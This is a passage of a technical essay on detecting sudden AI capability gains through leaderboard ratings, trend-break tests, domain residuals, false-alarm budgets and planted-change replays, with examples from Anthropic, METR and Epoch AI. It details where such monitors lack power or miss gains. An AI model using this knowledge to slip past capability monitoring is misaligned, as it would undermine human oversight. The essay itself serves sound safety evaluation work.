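| Glicko-2 | Updates live, but sets no alarm | 100 contests with the changed model show 57 to 163 points of the gain |
| Kernel smoothing and whole-history rating | No, they redraw the past | Depends on the smoothing, which blurs the date however much data there is |

### Use reference models to settle who changed

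An evaluator can attribute a change without new data by assuming that most models stayed the same and subtracting the median rating change from every model's change. In the first example, the changes were +161, −80 and −80 with the average rating held constant. Subtracting the median of −80 correctly gives +241, 0 and 0. But if A and B had both improved by 241 points, the same method would make C appear to have declined by 241 points.

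A reference model, R, removes the need for that assumption. Suppose R was as strong as A before the suspected change. If A has gained 241 points, it now beats R 80% of the time. If A's opponents declined instead, A still wins half of its comparisons with R. The 18-comparison test from the previous section can distinguish these two explanations. Running the same test on B and C would bring the total to 54 comparisons.

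The evaluator also needs results against R from before the change. A baseline of 100 contests has a margin of error of about ±68 points, which is small enough to recognise a gain of 241 but not one of 50. Comparing A with R indirectly, through B, takes 400 contests, 200 on each link, to match the precision of 100 direct contests (author's calculations). The indirect comparison also fails if B changes between the two sets of contests.

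If the data include reference models, the evaluator can set the average rating of those models, rather than of the whole board, to zero. A gain by A then raises only A's rating. With at least two references, the evaluator can also check them against each other. If their head-to-head win rate changes by more than chance would explain, the host may have altered one of them, or the prompts or judges may have changed.

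Ties might give some evidence where no reference exists. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) notes that strong chess players draw more often than weak ones, and develops ratings that allow for this. If AI models showed a similarly stable pattern, more ties between A and B could suggest that both had improved, even if they still beat each other equally often. In Arena-style votes, a tie may only mean that the voter couldn't judge the answers, so the evaluator would still need to test both models directly.

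## Test whether a new release breaks the trend

A new release has no record of its own, so an evaluator can only compare it with a forecast based on earlier models. Such forecasts use much less data than the number of votes suggests.

### Few releases, however many votes

Each vote on a new model makes its rating more precise, but the release adds only one data point to the trend. Models' true ratings also scatter around any trend, for reasons such as differences in size or an unusually successful training run. Suppose this scatter has a standard deviation of 10 rating points. With 1,000 votes on each model, noise in the votes raises the total standard deviation to about 15 points. With 27,189 votes each, the total is 10.2 points, and no number of votes can bring it below 10 (author's calculations).

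A prediction interval is the range in which the next release should fall if the old trend continues. The evaluator fits a straight line to the past releases and calculates the residual standard deviation, s, which measures how far releases typically fall from the line. The 95% interval for a new release at time x₀ is the line's forecast plus or minus

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx).

Here n is the number of past releases, x̄ is their average date, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that date. The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's scatter around the line. The next term accounts for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last for uncertainty about its slope. The multiplier t comes from Student's distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which allows for s being an estimate.

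With eight evenly spaced past releases, the sum under the root is 1 + 0.125 + 0.482 = 1.607. Its square root is 1.27, t is 2.45, and their product is 3.1. The ninth release must lie more than about 3.1 residual standard deviations above the line to fall outside the interval.

| Evenly spaced past releases | Distance above the line needed (in residual standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 3.1 |
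| 16 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 2.2 |

These figures are the author's calculations, which assume a straight trend with independent, normally distributed scatter. In the example above, the limit after eight releases is 46 points with 1,000 votes each, 32 points with 27,189, and 31 with unlimited votes. The test would catch a gain equal to the limit only about half the time. It would catch a gain four times in five only if the gain were about 4.3 residual standard deviations, or 43 points even with perfect measurement. The running example adds 2.1 points to the overall rating, far below any of these limits.

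An evaluator can lengthen the record by including older releases, but the trend may have changed since they came out.

### Breaks in the frontier trend

Ho and colleagues tested whether their benchmark-based capability scores could reveal a sudden acceleration. They generated artificial benchmark results in which benchmarks became harder at a steady pace, while models improved two, four or eight times as fast after a chosen date. They then estimated the models' capabilities from these results, as they would with real data, and fitted a line to the leading models' scores, with one bend at the date that gave the best fit. They counted the acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend, divided by the slope before it, exceeded a set threshold.

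With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, the method still flagged one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. An alarm is therefore only a reason to look further, and Ho and colleagues recommend using it that way. The rate is so high partly because the rule compares two estimated slopes without accounting for their uncertainty. When the bend is near the end of the record, only a few models determine the second slope, so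 ordinary scatter can make it look steep.

On real data, the same procedure placed a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 after it. The ratio of 1.95 is just under the threshold of two, so the rule would not have reported the clearest acceleration in the record, even with more than a year and a half of later data. Ho and colleagues call their method fairly ad hoc and suggest drawing on time-series analysis or sequential testing, which includes CUSUM and e-detectors.

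Epoch AI ran a similar search on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The trend rests on the 17 models that set a new record. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024, with progress of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it. Epoch AI also refitted the line to many resamples of the data. In 90% of the refits, progress after the break was 1.3 to 3.1 times as fast as before it, and the break fell between March 2023 and August 2024. The bent line beat a single straight one in 80% to 90% of resamples, depending on how heavily the criterion penalised the extra parameters. This is good evidence that progress sped up, but not of when or by how much. The analysis also didn't compare the bent line with a smooth curve.

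Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did make that comparison. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the machine-learning test WeirdML V2. The curves ranged from a straight line through bent lines, quadratics and exponentials to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Choosing the curve that best fitted the past would have favoured complicated ones.

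Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so there seems to have been both a jump and a faster rate of improvement. Several smooth curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

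WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. A monitor shouldn't assume that persuasion or laboratory skills accelerated in the same way.

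The scale can also create or hide a bend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human working time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This distortion probably can't explain the acceleration in METR's series, which Epoch AI dates to October 2024, when the leading models were just moving past the 2-to-30-minute range. On a corrected scale, progress before the bend would look slower, so the acceleration would be larger (author's inference).

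### The slope ratio for Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic applied the method to its own models when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, the model with the large gain in hacking. It built a version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It kept only the models that set a new company record and calculated the slope ratio with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

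The ratio ranged from 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 to about 4.3 with the break at Opus 4.6, which came only two months before Mythos Preview. Over two months, an error of 3 points in one model's score changes the slope by 18 points a year, more than the whole earlier trend (author's calculation). Such an error is plausible because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the index could not place it precisely. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

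The distance from the old line is a more stable measure. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, which rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, well within the usual scatter.

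If the eight models had been evenly spaced, Mythos Preview would fall outside the 95% prediction interval as long as the residual standard deviation was below about 1.9 points. At 1.5 points, the interval would extend 4.7 points above the trend. But if the error in Mythos Preview's own score added a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval would extend about 6.8 points and include the model (author's calculations). Mythos Preview was probably ahead of the trend, but the evidence is weaker than the ratio of 4.3 alone would imply.

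### Who or what caused the bend

Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on the cause of a speed-up, so the company had to explain the bend as well as measure it. It gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace:

- Interviews with the people involved traced the identifiable gains to human research done without significant help from AI.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work of earlier models, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview itself will speed up research.
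- Staff reported a productivity gain of about four times, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take a gain about ten times larger.
- Early claims that the model had made major discoveries on its own shrank when Anthropic followed them up.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but the public can't check them, because Anthropic gave further details of the research advance only to external reviewers. The second reason also implies that the slope ratio gives a late warning, because if Mythos Preview did speed up research, the effect would appear only in its successors.

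Critics have focused on the surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The Anthropic report predates Mythos Preview, but the later argument also relies on staff estimates of their own productivity.

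Those estimates could be too high or too low. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated that a true fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by about 1.75 times, much closer to the threshold than Anthropic's calculation implies. But according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Greenblatt puts the true gain at only about 1.6 times, which Todd estimates would speed up progress by about 1.2 times.

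Todd favours two simpler explanations. Anthropic may have been catching up after falling behind its rivals, or it may have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would produce gains sooner but at a pace it could not sustain. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. Outside estimates also placed it roughly on the public ECI trend, but this is weak evidence against an acceleration because the estimates come from converting Anthropic's own scores to the public scale, and the conversion may be wrong.

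Anthropic uses the slope ratio mainly to rule out acceleration. If overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. The logic is sound, but the test must be able to detect a real acceleration, and a trend based on a handful of models can miss one.

### Why one release can't separate a jump from faster progress

Suppose Opus 4.6 was on the old trend line and Mythos Preview, two months later, was 5.8 points above it. Three explanations fit this equally well and differ only in their predictions for later record-setting models (author's calculations).

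| Explanation | Mythos Preview | Two months later | Four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scatter | 5.8 points above the line | 0 | 0 |
| One-off jump | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Faster progress since Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 17.4 |

The last row implies a rate of about 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old one. A slope ratio calculated at this stage indicates faster progress in all three cases, because the fit cannot represent a jump. A better procedure is to fit a line with a step, a line with a bend and a line with both, then compare their forecasts as new models arrive.

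Opus 4.7's return to the trend is evidence against a lasting acceleration, but it isn't decisive, because Opus 4.7 is probably smaller than Mythos Preview and was released too soon to have benefited much from Mythos Preview's help. Opus 4.7 doesn't affect the slope ratio, because it didn't set a record. An evaluator should compare models of similar size or price as well as record-holders, since a developer that introduces a larger class of model will produce a jump among the record-holders but perhaps none among models of similar size or price.

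Even with clean data, detecting a faster trend takes several releases. Suppose new models arrive every two months, the residual standard deviation is 1.9 points, and the rate of gain doubles from 13.6 points a year after a jump of unknown size. A test at the 5% level would need about five releases after the jump, spread over eight months, to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. With three releases, the chance is below 40% (author's calculations, treating the residual standard deviation as known).

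### METR's assessment in November

By the autumn of 2026 there were more models to examine. METR's assessment drew on eleven weeks at Anthropic, including interviews with about fifteen employees and data on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

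Including models from all developers reduced the ratio to 1.4. METR said this could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A monitor should report alternative estimates like this one beside the main estimate, because the range across methods is wider than the statistical interval and includes values that imply almost no acceleration.

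METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This counts against one of Todd's proposals for the period as a whole.

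In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist offered a different reading of the same trend: OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have sped up only once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI sped up in 2024, with the first reasoning models, and Anthropic in late 2025, so Anthropic's speedup may come from the same change in training methods, arriving later. This is a serious alternative because it doesn't depend on help from AI researchers and explains why the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. An evaluator should test each developer's trend as well as the overall frontier, though splitting the data leaves even fewer models in each series.

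dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also matched the data quite well, although METR's evidence seemed to rule out a jump alone. So seven months and several models after Mythos Preview, analysts could reject the simplest account but still could not say how much of the gain was a step and how much was a change of pace.

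Whether a release breaks the trend affects policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had done so, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low. Cotra also quotes a securities filing from the same week, in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A slope ratio with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 could not have shown whether the true ratio was above two.

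### How TasteVal tests for a break

A better test accounts for the analyst's search for the break. Given enough possible dates, one will usually split random scatter into two lines with different slopes. A Chow test compares the errors around one line with the errors around two. If the date was known beforehand, standard tables show how large the improvement in fit must be. If the analyst chose the date that gave the largest improvement, the thresholds in those tables are too low, and the analyst must instead compare the result with the largest improvement found in simulated or resampled data.

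*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a version of this test for unknown dates. Its benchmark has eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designs experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. The benchmark's main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. A multiplier of two means the model needed half as much computing time as the expert.

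The test placed a break at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 (p < 0.001). The multiplier had been doubling every 14 months and then began to double every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn calculated this interval by resampling the tasks and runs and choosing the break date again each time, so it includes uncertainty about the date. They did not resample the models, so the interval leaves out the scatter between releases, which would remain even if TasteVal had a thousand tasks.

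The same runs showed no significant break (p = 0.12) when measured by the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing time used. That quality doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models had become much quicker at reaching good results, but the quality of their final results had not accelerated to match. An evaluator should decide in advance which measure matters for the danger in question. Speed might matter most for an attacker with a deadline, but the best achievable result is more likely to matter most for a weapon that nobody has yet been able to build.

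### Predict the domain score from the general score

All the tests above look for a change in overall progress, but the running example shows almost no such change because its gain is confined to one domain. To find that kind of gain, the evaluator should calculate the domain residual, which is the model's score in the domain minus the score that its general ability predicts.

Ho and colleagues show that the prediction works well enough to be useful. Their single capability score explained 71% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. A domain-specific gain would appear in the variation that the score doesn't explain.

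The evaluator fits the relationship on earlier models and leaves the new one out:

log-odds of success in the domain = a + b × general score + residual.

Log-odds keep the relationship close to a straight line when pass rates approach 0% or 100%. The general score should exclude all tests from the domain, or part of the gain will raise the prediction and make the gain look smaller. The evaluator should test all the models without safeguards and with the same tools and budget.

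Suppose the general score predicts that a new model will solve half of a set of hacking tasks. Eight earlier models, evenly spaced in general ability, have domain residuals with a standard deviation of 50 Elo points. The new model is one step ahead of the best of them, so the limit is again 3.1 standard deviations, or 155 points. A pass rate above 71% exceeds that limit. The model in the running example solves 80%, which is 241 points above the forecast, so it triggers an alarm on its first test.

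On the domain test, the gain would stand out if the residual standard deviation were below 78 points. In overall ratings, the same gain would stand out only if the standard deviation around the trend were below 0.7 points (author's calculations). The domain test doesn't need to be very large, because a hundred tasks with a pass rate near 50% add an error of only about 35 points.

With the residual, an evaluator also doesn't have to separate a jump from faster progress. To choose safeguards, the evaluator needs to know whether this model is unexpectedly good at the dangerous task, and can judge that from one release. Most causes of generally faster progress, such as more training compute or better research tools, raise the domain score and the forecast together, so they change the residual little.

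TasteVal provides a real example of a domain improving faster than general ability. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against the ECI instead of the release date, the break remained. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and with every 4.6 points afterwards. Ten points beyond the break, a model would have about 2.9 times the multiplier expected from the old relationship. The central estimates also imply that after the break the ECI was rising about 1.4 times as fast as before, while the multiplier was growing 4.7 times as fast (author's calculations). Most of the acceleration was therefore specific to the skill TasteVal measures.

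A model can have a large residual without any sudden gain if its developer's models are usually strong in that area. For example, Claude models are often better at coding than their general score predicts, so they may beat their forecasts on hacking tasks every time. The evaluator should compare each new residual with those of the same developer's earlier models. If the earlier residuals were 60, 75 and 65 points, a new one of 70 would be normal, but 240 would be unusual.

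If nearly all earlier models scored close to zero on a new benchmark, their results give little information about how quickly scores should rise. The next capable model may then appear to beat its forecast only because the fitted line was wrong. Forecasts are more reliable on tasks that earlier models sometimes solved. A developer can also add results from saved training checkpoints, which provide many more data points than releases do. But checkpoints from one training run tend to deviate from the line together, so twenty of them provide much less information than twenty separate models.

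The residual can stay small even as a model becomes dangerous. If a model gets better at hacking because it has become much better at programming, and the general score contains many programming tests, the forecast hacking score rises along with the actual one. The same happens when every ability improves at once. The evaluator should therefore compare the raw domain score with the capability threshold at every release, regardless of the residual.

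## Set the false-alarm limit and measure detection power

Many of the detection delays calculated so far assume a limit of one false alarm per million comparisons, a convenient figure that no one has had to justify. An evaluator running a monitor has to choose a limit and justify it, because a stricter limit delays the detection of real gains.

### Choose the threshold from costs

A false alarm takes up staff time, may hold back a release and makes people slower to believe the next alarm. A late alarm costs whatever harm the model does in the meantime. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give Shiryaev's way of combining the two, which is to minimise

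probability of a false alarm + λ × expected delay,

where λ is the price of one unit of delay, measured in false alarms. This formula covers a single run that ends at the first alarm. For a monitor that runs for years, it is easier to work with money per week:

expected cost per week = F/A + r × H × d.

Here F is the cost of a false alarm, A is the average number of weeks between false alarms, r is the expected number of real gains per week, H is the harm per week of delay, and d is the average delay in weeks. A higher threshold increases both A and d. By the simple formula for CUSUM, d grows with the logarithm of A, divided by the evidence E that a changed model provides each week. The total cost is then lowest when

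A = F × E / (r × H).

In an invented example, an evaluator runs 20 comparisons a week on hacking tasks, where the feared gain would raise the win rate from 50% to 80%. Each comparison provides 0.193 units of evidence, so E is 3.86. A false alarm costs $50,000, a real gain comes once in 100 weeks, and each week of delay does $500,000 of harm. The best average time between false alarms is 50,000 × 3.86 / (0.01 × 500,000), or about 39 weeks.

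The author's calculations in the table test this with the simplified CUSUM, which adds one point for a win and subtracts two for a loss. They assume independent comparisons and no ties.

| Alarm threshold | Weeks between false alarms | Delay in weeks | Expected cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.6 | $13,700 |
| 8 | 13 | 0.8 | $7,800 |
| 10 | 36 | 1.1 | $6,700 |
| 12 | 97 | 1.3 | $7,100 |
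| 16 | 675 | 1.8 | $9,100 |
| 25 | 51,000 | 2.9 | $14,700 |

The last row shows the limit of one false alarm per million comparisons, which costs more than twice as much as the best threshold.

The harm per week is the hardest number to estimate, but the threshold can still work reasonably well if the estimate is far off. If the true harm were $5 million a week, the best threshold would be 6, and keeping it at 10 would cost about 38% more. If nobody will put a dollar value on the harm, the evaluator can choose the threshold based on the longest acceptable delay instead. In this example, an average delay of just under a week means accepting a false alarm about every 22 weeks.

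The formula assigns every false alarm the same cost, which is too optimistic if alarms are frequent. If repeated false alarms make staff take an extra week to act on a real one, that adds r × H, or $5,000 a week, which nearly doubles the cost at the best threshold. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, reports that the people who built the main American system for monitoring vaccines had the same worry, that false signals would overwhelm the staff responding to them and leave less time for real ones.

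Harm may also grow with time, for example as more attackers learn what a model can do. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM for this case that adds a constant to every score. If the harm doubled each week, the constant would be 0.035 at 20 comparisons a week, compared with a score of 0.470 for a win (author's calculation). Using a larger H in the cost formula is simpler and probably matters more.

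### What an alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common real gains are, as well as on the test. The trend test flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulations without one. If it caught 90% of real accelerations and one release in ten had one, then out of 1,000 releases it would flag 90 of the 100 with an acceleration and 342 of the 900 without. Only 90 of the 432 alarms, or 21%, would be real. With a false positive rate of 5% and the same detection rate, there would be 45 false alarms, and 67% of the alarms would be real.

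| Share of releases with a real gain | Alarms that are real, at 38% false positives | Alarms that are real, at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 15% |
| 10% | 21% | 67% |
| 30% | 50% | 89% |

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth investigating. In the invented case, investigating at once wastes $50,000 if the alarm is false, and waiting a week to be certain costs $500,000 if it is real. Investigating at once is cheaper on average when the probability of a real gain exceeds 9%, so an alarm with a 21% chance of being real easily justifies it. If holding back a release by mistake costs $2 million, the same calculation puts the threshold for holding it back at 80%. Neither test's alarm reaches that probability on its own when one release in ten brings a gain (author's calculations).

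The absence of an alarm is also informative if the test really has 90% power. When the test with a 38% false-positive rate raises no alarm, the probability of a real acceleration falls from 10% to 1.8%.

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of weekly checks on the health records of 9.2 million Americans. The Vaccine Safety Datalink monitored five vaccines for five to seven possible harms each. Nine of its ten signals were spurious. The causes included poor estimates of the background rate, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, badly chosen comparison groups, and chance. Most of these have counterparts on a leaderboard, where the operator may change the vote filters or the mix of prompts may shift.

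The tenth signal led to a change in national policy. Davis reports that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox doubled young children's risk of seizures compared with separate injections. The system averaged about one signal every 16 weeks and had epidemiologists to investigate them, so one real signal in ten was evidently tolerable.

An evaluator can't get this success rate from a simulation. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) tested methods for spotting disease outbreaks in daily health reports. At least 97% of detections were correct for every method. Noufaily and colleagues point out that this figure is not very informative, because they put exactly one outbreak into each simulated series. In real data, where outbreaks are rare, an alarm can be more likely to be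 false than true even if the method rarely errs.

### Many checks at once

Suppose an evaluator monitors eight models for five abilities each and checks each of the 40 combinations once a week. If each combination gives a false alarm once every 200 weeks on average, the whole system gives one about every five weeks. Larger systems give more false alarms. Public Health England analysed more than 12,000 series of health reports every day. The most specific method that Noufaily and colleagues tested was wrong on 1.9% of days without an outbreak, which would mean about 230 false alarms a day across that many series (author's calculation).

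The simplest remedy is to divide the false-alarm limit among the checks. For an overall rate of one false alarm in 200 weeks, each of the 40 checks can raise only one every 8,000 weeks. Detecting a jump from 50% to 80% then takes an average of 49 comparisons instead of about 30, which adds nearly a week at 20 comparisons a week on targeted tasks (author's calculations).

The checks don't need equal shares of the false-alarm budget. Halme and Koivunen describe detectors with different thresholds, set by weights that add up to one. If the check for hacking on the most capable model gets half the budget, its threshold rises by log 2 instead of log 40, and its delay by about 4 comparisons instead of 19. The other 39 checks each take about 3 or 4 comparisons longer than under equal shares (author's calculations, using the simple formula). This is a good trade if one ability is much more dangerous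 than the rest.

Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of reported changes that are false. It suits a system in which many real changes are expected and one false report among twenty does little damage. However, *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that this approach has a problem when monitoring continues over time. Even if nothing ever changes, any detector with a finite average run length eventually raises an alarm, and waiting to report that first alarm gives a false discovery rate of 100%.

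Some earlier methods avoid this by raising their thresholds over time, but Halme and Koivunen note that they can then be slow to detect late changes. Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead let the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring, and call the ratio of the two "error over patience". If the evaluator sets this ratio at 1 per 200 weeks, then on average at most 5% of the changes reported after an expected 10 weeks are false, and at most 50% after an expected 100 weeks. Because the guarantee weakens with time, an evaluator should quote it with the period it covers.

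Each check runs its own e-detector, and the evaluator ranks the 40 totals every week. A single check counts as a change if its total reaches 40 × 200 = 8,000. Two checks count if each reaches 4,000, and five count if each reaches 1,600. The checks will depend on one another if the same people judge several models. This is acceptable as long as each e-detector stays valid given the results of all the others.

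Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared the approaches on 100 simulated streams over 400 observations. Each change raised a stream's mean by half a standard deviation. They measured delay as the average number of observations until a method had flagged 80% of the changed streams.

| Method | Chance of any false alarm if nothing changes | Delay when 10 streams change | Delay when 50 streams change |
|---|---|---|---|
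| No adjustment for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Control the false discovery rate | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| Divide the budget | 3% | 104 | 112 |

Controlling the false discovery rate, shown in the second row, helps when several streams change together, as after a major release that improves many abilities. If only one stream changes, as in the running example, its threshold is the same as when the budget is divided equally. But harmless gains in other abilities also lower the alarm threshold for hacking, which makes a false alarm there more likely just when the evaluator is busiest. Dangerous abilities should therefore have their own budget.

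### Confirm a cheap alarm with a second test

The evaluator can also keep the sensitive checks, accept a false alarm every five weeks, and follow each alarm with a separate test. Suppose the test is 40 new targeted comparisons against an equal opponent, and the model must win at least 27 to pass. An unchanged model passes 1.9% of the time, so a false alarm gets through both stages about once in five years. A model whose true win rate has risen to 80% passes 98% of the time (author's calculations).

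The first alarm comes after about 30 comparisons on average, compared with 49 when the budget is divided. The evaluator runs the second test's 40 comparisons only after an alarm, and can finish them in a day or two. This is usually the best arrangement for a small team, but it is less reliable for smaller gains. The second test confirms the gain in only 70% of models whose win rate has risen to 70%, and in 21% of those at 60%. If gains of that size matter, the test needs more comparisons.

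A second test can also make a poor first test more useful. When the trend test, which has a 38% false-positive rate, raises an alarm, the chance that the alarm is real is 21%. If an independent test with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate confirms the alarm, that chance rises to 83%, which exceeds the 80% threshold for holding back a release in the invented case.

These figures assume the tests are independent. If harder coding prompts caused the first alarm, more votes on the same prompts will probably confirm it. The second test therefore needs new tasks and different judges, and must exclude the results that set off the first alarm. *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* uses a weaker safeguard by counting an outbreak as detected only after alarms on three consecutive days. This filters out one-day flukes but not false alarms caused by a lasting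 error in the baseline.

Health agencies have long worked in two stages, first detecting statistical signals and then evaluating them. At Public Health England, staff assessed the risk after statistical alarms and acted on only a small proportion of them. Vaccine research is less consistent. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by employees of the drug company Pfizer, found that 12 of 18 recent monitoring studies stopped at detecting signals, while the other six went on to a more rigorous evaluation. The review illustrates why evaluation matters with the shingles vaccine Shingrix. Early monitoring signalled a fivefold risk of a rare nerve disorder, but the increase did not last. Gandhi and colleagues note that the first people to receive a vaccine tend to be at higher risk than later recipients. The first users of a new AI model are also unlikely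 to be typical.

### Plant changes to measure power

Calculations of detection delay assume tidy data. An evaluator can test how a detector performs in practice by adding a known change to real past votes and checking whether the detector finds it.

Disease surveillance researchers have tested their methods in this way for years. In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) added 310 artificial outbreaks to real daily counts from emergency departments around Seattle, using four kinds of illness and 183 start dates to make 226,920 datasets. Each of the six methods averaged one alert per 100 days on the unaltered data. The best method detected 54% of the outbreaks overall, 85% when the illness normally brought in two patients a day, and 28% when it brought in 60. The same number of extra patients is harder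 to detect when the usual count is higher, much as a gain in hacking is harder to detect among votes on everything else.

The same procedure works on a leaderboard:

1. Set the detector's threshold on the unaltered votes, so that it raises alarms at the rate the evaluator has chosen.
2. Choose a model, a date, and a kind of prompt with the required share of the votes.
3. From that date on, replace the model's results on those prompts with those of a stronger model.
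4. Run the detector and record whether it raises an alarm, how long after the date, and whether it had already raised one before.
5. Repeat with other dates and models, and with gains and shares of different sizes.

The first step sets the rate of alerts, some of which may be true. Jackson and colleagues chose this measure because their real counts probably included actual outbreaks. Old votes may likewise reflect unannounced model updates.

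LMArena's public ranking package can refit the ratings after each replacement, and its introduction shows how to load a set of votes that the company released in July 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists 128,287 items and 53 models in this set. Arena has also released the full history of its published leaderboards, but the history contains scores without individual votes, so an evaluator can't replace results in it.

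The third step is difficult because Arena's users almost never submit the same prompt to two different pairs of models. The evaluator therefore has no result for the stronger model on a given prompt and has to use one from a similar prompt. With 53 models, there are 1,378 possible pairs and about 93 votes per pair, so a domain with a 1% share has about one vote per pair. The range of model strengths is also limited. In LMArena's example, the top model is 63 points above the tenth, which corresponds to a win rate of only 59%. To plant a gain of 241 points, the evaluator will usually have to generate the new results at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, keeping ties as common as they are in the real votes (author's calculations).

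The next table gives the average delays to expect from a replay, in votes on the changed model, if the tags are perfect, opponents are equal and there are no ties. These are the author's calculations, using the threshold of 10 from the invented case.

| Win rate in the domain after the change | 1% share | 5% share | 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13,200 | 2,600 | 660 |
| 70% | 4,300 | 850 | 210 |
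| 80% | 2,100 | 430 | 110 |
| No change (votes per false alarm) | 73,000 | 15,000 | 3,600 |

If delays in the replay are much longer than these, the tags or the baseline probably need work. There are too few released votes to test every cell. An average model has about 4,800, so a change planted halfway through leaves only 2,400 votes for detecting it. That is barely enough for the running example and far too few for a gain to 60% at the same share.

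The report should give the proportion of planted changes that the detector missed, separately from the delay for those it caught. Otherwise, a detector that catches only huge changes may look fast. Noufaily and colleagues guard against this by scoring a missed outbreak as if its whole length had passed before detection. They also found that no method was best on every measure. The method with the fewest false alarms missed more of the small outbreaks, while another typically raised the alarm two to three days earlier.

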